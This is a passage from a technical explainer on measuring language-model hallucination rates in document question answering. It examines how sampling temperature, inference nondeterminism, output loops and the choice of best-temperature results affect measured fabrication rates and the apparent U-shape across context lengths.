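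For each model, the main test would compare the hallucination rate at the chosen minimum with the rates on both sides, question by question, using standard errors clustered by collection. The open-source Python library *evalci* (2026) implements clustered standard errors and comparisons between evaluations. As a check, a second test would compare all seven rates with the best-fitting curve that never falls as context length increases.

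The study should also include a comparison where no real difference exists, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* does. For example, the model could answer every question twice at 32,000 tokens, with the surrounding documents randomly selected anew each time. If significant differences appear more often than the significance threshold allows, the standard errors are too small.

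All of this would take about 7.4 billion input tokens for the four models, roughly 4% of what Roig's larger study used.

A model's U would count as confirmed only if both the fall and the rise were statistically significant. Failing to find a U would not prove that the rate is monotonic, so the study should also set in advance the smallest dip that matters, such as three points. If the confidence intervals ruled out a fall of that size anywhere on the curve, the property firm could ignore any smaller dip.

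## How sampling temperature changes the measured rate

Temperature can change the average fabrication rate, and it changes how much results vary between runs. Most tests find a clear effect on the variation but little on the average.

### The average rate and the variation between runs

Assume, for simplicity, that a model can respond to a probe about a missing pet deposit in only two ways, by inventing an amount or by abstaining. The temperature formula then gives the chance of a fabrication as

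p = 1 / (1 + exp(−g / T))

where g is the score of the invented amount minus the score of the abstention. Suppose the property firm has ten such probes. On two of them the invented amount scores 1 point higher, and on the other eight the abstention scores 2 points higher.

| Temperature | Chance of fabrication, two probes | Chance of fabrication, eight probes | Average rate | Standard deviation between runs |
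|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 20.0% | 0 points |
| 0.5 | 88.1% | 1.8% | 19.1% | 5.9 points |
| 1 | 73.1% | 11.9% | 24.2% | 11.1 points |

As temperature increases, the average rate falls slightly and then rises. At a higher temperature, the model sometimes avoids the two fabrications it would always make at temperature 0, but it also sometimes fabricates answers to the eight probes on which it would abstain. Whether the rate falls overall depends on the score gaps and the number of probes of each kind, so the formula alone is not enough to predict it. Randomness can raise the rate more for a model that rarely fabricates at temperature 0 than for one that usually does.

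The variation between runs grows steadily with temperature. Averaging eight runs at temperature 1 would reduce the standard deviation from 11.1 points to 3.9. At temperature 0, all eight runs would give exactly 20%, but the result would still be imprecise, because a different set of ten probes might give 10% or 40%.

### Why answers vary at temperature 0

In practice, a model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0. Horace He explains why in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines.

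Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the total. With three digits of precision, 1,230 + 4 rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 still gives 1,230. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,230 + 8 rounds to 1,240. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which a user cannot see or control. If two candidate tokens have almost the same score, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ.

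Horace He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3 235B-A22B 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". When he changed the software so that batch size no longer affected the order in which numbers were added, all 1,000 responses were identical. In a separate speed test, the fastest version of the changed software took 42 seconds, compared with 26 seconds for the original.

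The same model shows signs of this variation in Roig's larger study, where its fabrication rates at temperature 0 were 24.01% and 21.63% on two servers. Those rates fit 242 and 218 fabrications out of 1,008 responses, or 126 probes asked eight times each. If the model had answered each probe the same way all eight times, both counts would be multiples of eight, and neither is. The same is true if there were 63 probes. So some answers probably changed between runs on a single server, as well as between servers.

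Some newer commercial models ignore the temperature setting, so a firm that uses one has to ask the same question several times to learn how much the answers vary.

### Temperature 0 against three higher settings

Roig compared temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0 across 90 combinations of model, context length and hardware. The table shows how often temperature 0 gave the best result and how often one of the other three did.

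| Measure | 0 best | 0.4, 0.7 or 1.0 best |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 54 | 36 |
| Accuracy on questions that combine documents | 51 | 39 |
| Accuracy on single-document questions | 42 | 48 |
| Fabrication rate | 42 | 48 |

From the last row, Roig concludes that higher temperatures reduce fabrication for most models. But this row compares temperature 0 with the best of three higher temperatures. If the four results differed only by noise, temperature 0 would have the lowest fabrication rate in about a quarter of the 90 combinations, or about 22, and one of the higher temperatures would have the lowest rate in the other 68. Temperature 0 actually had the lowest rate in 42, almost five standard errors more than expected.

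That calculation treats the 90 combinations as independent, which they are not. The study has only 72 pairs of model and context length, so at least 18 combinations repeat a pair on different hardware. Many of the pairs also share a model, and all models at a given length answered the same probes. But even with 35 independent results, one for each model, a 47% share of wins would be about three standard errors above 25%.

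Ties may also distort the table's totals. On one type of server, DeepSeek V3.1 had a fabrication rate of 14.38% at temperatures 0, 0.4 and 0.7. Roig does not explain how the table counts such cases. If Roig counted ties for the lowest rate in favor of temperature 0, the total for that temperature is too high.

Temperature 0 had the lowest fabrication rate in 42 of the 90 combinations, but that does not prove it is better on average. If the rate changes gradually with temperature, the lowest rate will usually be at one end of the range. If higher temperatures gradually raised the rate in half of the combinations and lowered it in the other half, temperature 0 would have the lowest rate in 45 of the 90, close to the actual number. The count therefore suggests that temperature affects fabrication, but the direction may vary by model. Roig's tables do not include the average fabrication rate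 at each temperature, which would show whether one setting is better overall.

The differences were usually small. At 32,000 tokens, the median gap in overall accuracy between a model's best and worst temperatures was about 2 percentage points, and at 200,000 most gaps were below 2 points. Three models had much larger gaps:

- Llama 3.2 3B, 8.77 points at 32,000 tokens
- Llama 3.1 405B, 7.89 points at 32,000 tokens
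- GLM 4.6, 7.54 points at 200,000 tokens

Some of the typical 2-point gap between temperatures is probably noise. When Roig ran seven models at temperature 0 on two types of hardware, each model's overall accuracy differed between the two by 0.58 points on average. If the noise follows a normal distribution, each measurement has a standard deviation of about 0.5 points, and the highest and lowest of four measurements would differ by about 1.1 points on average even if temperature had no effect. Fabrication rates differed by an average of 1.4 points between the two types of hardware, so noise alone would produce a gap of about 2.6 points among four temperatures.

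Temperature mattered more for questions that require combining documents. Accuracy on these questions varied across temperatures by 10.61 points for Qwen 2.5 32B at 32,000 tokens and by 11.87 points for GLM 4.6 at 128,000. The choice of model mattered far more than temperature, since overall accuracy at 32,000 tokens ranged from 24.8% to 97.4% across models.

### Different answers, similar accuracy

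A small study from Old Dominion University, *Temperature-Induced Uncertainty in Fixed-Context Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), measures variation in a model's answers separately from their accuracy. It used nine questions about a machine-learning textbook (three easy, three moderate and three hard) and kept the retrieved passages for each question fixed. The model answered each question 30 times at each of five temperatures from 0 to 1.0, for a total of 1,350 answers.

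The study measured variation by converting each answer into an embedding and calculating how far apart the embeddings were. The answers varied more as the temperature rose. Answers to the hard questions began to diverge at lower temperatures than the rest and diverged the most. A language model also scored every answer from 0 to 1, and the average was 0.9981 for how well the passages supported the answers and 0.9959 for correctness.

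Across all 1,350 answers, the total shortfall in support was equivalent to fewer than three completely unsupported answers. With so few errors and only nine distinct questions, the test cannot show whether temperature changes the hallucination rate. It does show that answers can vary considerably while nearly all remain supported, so a firm shouldn't treat varied wording as a sign of hallucination.

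Raising the temperature can also change a wrong answer without correcting it. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) sampled ten answers to each question to test how persistent confident factual errors are. At temperatures up to 0.5, the models repeated the same wrong name or entity in more than 82% of answers. At 0.7, Mistral repeated it in 68.4% and Qwen in 72.3%, but fewer than 7.1% of the new answers were correct. At 1.0, the original error became less common, but accuracy did not recover. If the firm's model invents a $300 pet deposit at temperature 0, a higher setting may just change it to $250, which also counts as a fabrication.

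Average hallucination rates often change little with sampling temperature. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) asked models to support their claims with citations over several turns of conversation, without supplying documents. GLM 4.7 hallucinated in 77.1% of its claims at temperature 0, 77.2% at 0.6 and 77.5% at 1. Claude Opus 4.5 went from 60.0% at 0 to 59.6% at 1. GLM 4.7's rate varied more on legal questions: 67.7%, 64.6% and 69.4% at the same three settings.

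*Grounded Optimization* (2026) tested GPT-4.1-nano on a task closer to document question answering, rewriting personal documents without adding false information. Without safeguards, the model averaged 2.48 detected hallucinations per document at temperature 0 and 1.72 at 0.7. The totals imply only 25 documents at each temperature, and the standard deviations were larger than the averages. If the two sets of results are independent, the difference is only 0.8 standard errors. With safeguards, the total number of detected hallucinations instead rose from three at temperature 0 to six at 1.0, but these counts are also too small to establish an effect.

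Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, found that asking the same question repeatedly at a high temperature often fails to reveal hallucinations. This common method assumes that invented answers will disagree. They usually sampled ten answers per question at temperature 1.0 and grouped them by meaning. Depending on the dataset, all the answers fell into one group for 39% to 99% of the questions that produced a hallucination. Their grouping method may have missed some differences, such as a changed figure in a long summary. Still, matching answers do not prove that the source document supports them.

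### Endless loops at low temperatures

Temperature has a much clearer effect on coherence loss, or looping output. The table shows the share of all responses in Roig's larger study that ended in loops.

| Model and context length | T = 0 | T = 0.4 | T = 0.7 | T = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 128,000 | 14.05% | 10.64% | 6.34% | 2.05% |
| Qwen3 4B, 200,000 | 13.29% | 12.41% | 11.10% | 8.44% |
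| Qwen3 Next 80B-A3B, 200,000 | 4.80% | 4.21% | 3.00% | 1.82% |
| GLM 4.6, 200,000 | 4.64% | 3.79% | 2.15% | 0.14% |
| GLM 4.7, 200,000 | 2.59% | 1.57% | 0.34% | 0.05% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 128,000 | 1.00% | 1.51% | 1.88% | 0.05% |

Roig lists ten models with significant coherence loss, and for eight of them the rate fell with each increase in temperature. Llama 3.2 1B was one of the two exceptions. At 32,000 tokens, most models had almost no coherence loss at any temperature.

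Roig's explanation is that repetition can reinforce itself. Once a phrase has appeared several times, another repetition may become the most probable continuation. At temperature 0 the model always picks that continuation, so it can't escape the loop. At higher temperatures, it has a chance of escaping at every token.

The temperature formula shows how quickly that chance grows. Suppose the token that continues the loop scores 7 points higher than a single alternative that would end it. Roig's first study allowed at least 25,000 tokens of output, and over 25,000 tokens the chance of escaping is about 0.06% at temperature 0.4, 68% at 0.7 and nearly 100% at 1.0. Real loops differ in strength, so the decline across many responses would be more gradual. Some loops may be so strong that even temperature 1.0 rarely breaks them, as Qwen3 4B's rate of 8.44% suggests.

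Loops probably have little effect on RIKER's fabrication rates. In the first study, Roig reports that for most models, fewer than 0.5% of single-document questions and probes led to loops. Most loops came from questions that combine documents. The testing software cuts off a looping response, records it and continues the test. A looping response to a probe counts as a fabrication if it doesn't abstain before the cutoff.

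GLM 4.7's fabrication rate rose by 36 percentage points between 128,000 and 200,000 tokens, which is too much for loops to explain. Probes made up about a third of the questions, so even if every loop at temperature 0 had been on a probe, loops would have affected only about 8% of the probes.

Loops affect the measured rate more when a test counts every failed response as a hallucination. At temperature 0, GLM 4.7 had no loops at 32,000 tokens and looped in 0.29% of responses at 128,000. At 200,000 tokens, counting loops as hallucinations would add 2.59 percentage points to its hallucination rate at temperature 0 and 0.05 points at temperature 1.0.

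#### Fewer loops but lower accuracy

Raising the temperature can reduce looping but also lower accuracy. In the first study, Roig reran GLM 4.6 at 200,000 tokens to test a higher temperature. Raising it from 0.4 to 1.0 cut the number of loops from 184 to 4 out of 4,200 responses, but overall accuracy fell from 37% to 27%. The model gave about 420 fewer correct answers even though 180 more responses finished.

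Finishing those responses could not have helped much, because nearly all of the loops were on questions that combine documents, and GLM 4.6 answered only 19.6% of such questions correctly at this length. At that rate, 180 more finished responses would add about 35 correct answers and 145 wrong ones or abstentions. The higher temperature must also have made other answers worse.

The drop may be about 7 points instead of 10, because the study's main results give an accuracy of 34.3% at temperature 0.4. A 7-point drop would be similar to the 7.54-point gap between GLM 4.6's best and worst temperatures in the larger study.

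If the property firm's model loops while adding up the rent on 60 leases, someone will see that there is no answer. A wrong total is harder to notice because it looks like any other number. Raising the temperature can reduce loops but produce more wrong totals, so visible failures can fall while the hallucination rate rises.

### Choosing the best temperature at each length

Most of the fabrication rates given in earlier sections from Roig's larger study are each model's lowest across temperatures, chosen separately at each context length. Choosing the lowest makes these rates look slightly too good. On average, the lowest of four equally noisy measurements is about one standard deviation below the true value. Some models ran at all four temperatures on two types of hardware, which gives eight measurements, and the lowest of eight is on average about 1.4 standard deviations too low.

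This bias can change the curve's shape as well as lower it, because it is larger where the measurements are noisier. The test at 32,000 tokens had the fewest probes, so choosing the lowest rate may lower the curve most there and understate the rise with length.

Choosing temperatures by overall accuracy gives a rough check. The next table compares the two methods for the average of the 11 models tested at every length and for the FP8 copy of Qwen3 235B.

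| Fabrication rate | 32,000 | 128,000 | 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 models, lowest rate | 23.6% | 26.6% | 39.1% |
| 11 models, most accurate temperature | 23.9% | 26.9% | 40.0% |
| Qwen3 235B FP8, lowest rate | 23.31% | 21.81% | 32.94% |
| Qwen3 235B FP8, most accurate temperature | 23.61% | 23.54% | 34.66% |

The average hardly changes with temperature, so temperature does not explain the overall rise. But the dip for the FP8 copy of Qwen3 235B shrinks from 1.5 points to 0.07, so a 1.5-point dip is small enough to depend on the choice of temperature.

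Choosing by accuracy can itself create a U-shape, even without noise. In this invented example, the fabrication rate rises with context length at both temperatures.

| | 32,000 | 128,000 | 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0 | 8% | 10% | 14% |
| Temperature 1 | 12% | 13% | 17% |
| Most accurate temperature | 12% (T = 1) | 10% (T = 0) | 14% (T = 0) |

If temperature 1 gives the best overall accuracy at the shortest context length and temperature 0 gives the best at the two longer ones, the selected hallucination rates are 12%, 10% and 14%, from shortest to longest. The drop from 12% to 10% is due entirely to the change in temperature.

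If the true hallucination rate rises with context length at every temperature, the lowest rate across temperatures must rise too, because whichever temperature is best at a longer length had a lower rate at a shorter one. Only noise could then produce a dip in the lowest measured rates. However, choosing the lowest rate can hide a real dip. For example, if the rates at three increasing context lengths were 12%, 9% and 14% at temperature 0 and 8%, 10% and 15% at temperature 1, the lowest rates would be 8%, 9% and 14%. These rise throughout, although the rate at temperature 0 falls and then rises.

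The same reasoning strengthens the case for GLM 4.7's U-shape. Its lowest fabrication rates at any temperature were 16.27% at 32,000 tokens, 10.42% at the middle length and 46.73% at 200,000. At whichever temperature produced the 10.42%, the rates at the other two lengths must have been at least 16.27% and 46.73%. The measured rates at that temperature therefore form a U, with a dip of at least 5.85 points. This assumes that Roig used the same type of hardware at all three lengths, and noise could still account for part of the dip.

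Once Roig's raw outputs are released, researchers could avoid these selection effects by plotting 44 curves, one for each of the 11 models at each of the four temperatures. A U-shape that appears at only one temperature is more likely to be noise than one that also appears at neighboring temperatures.
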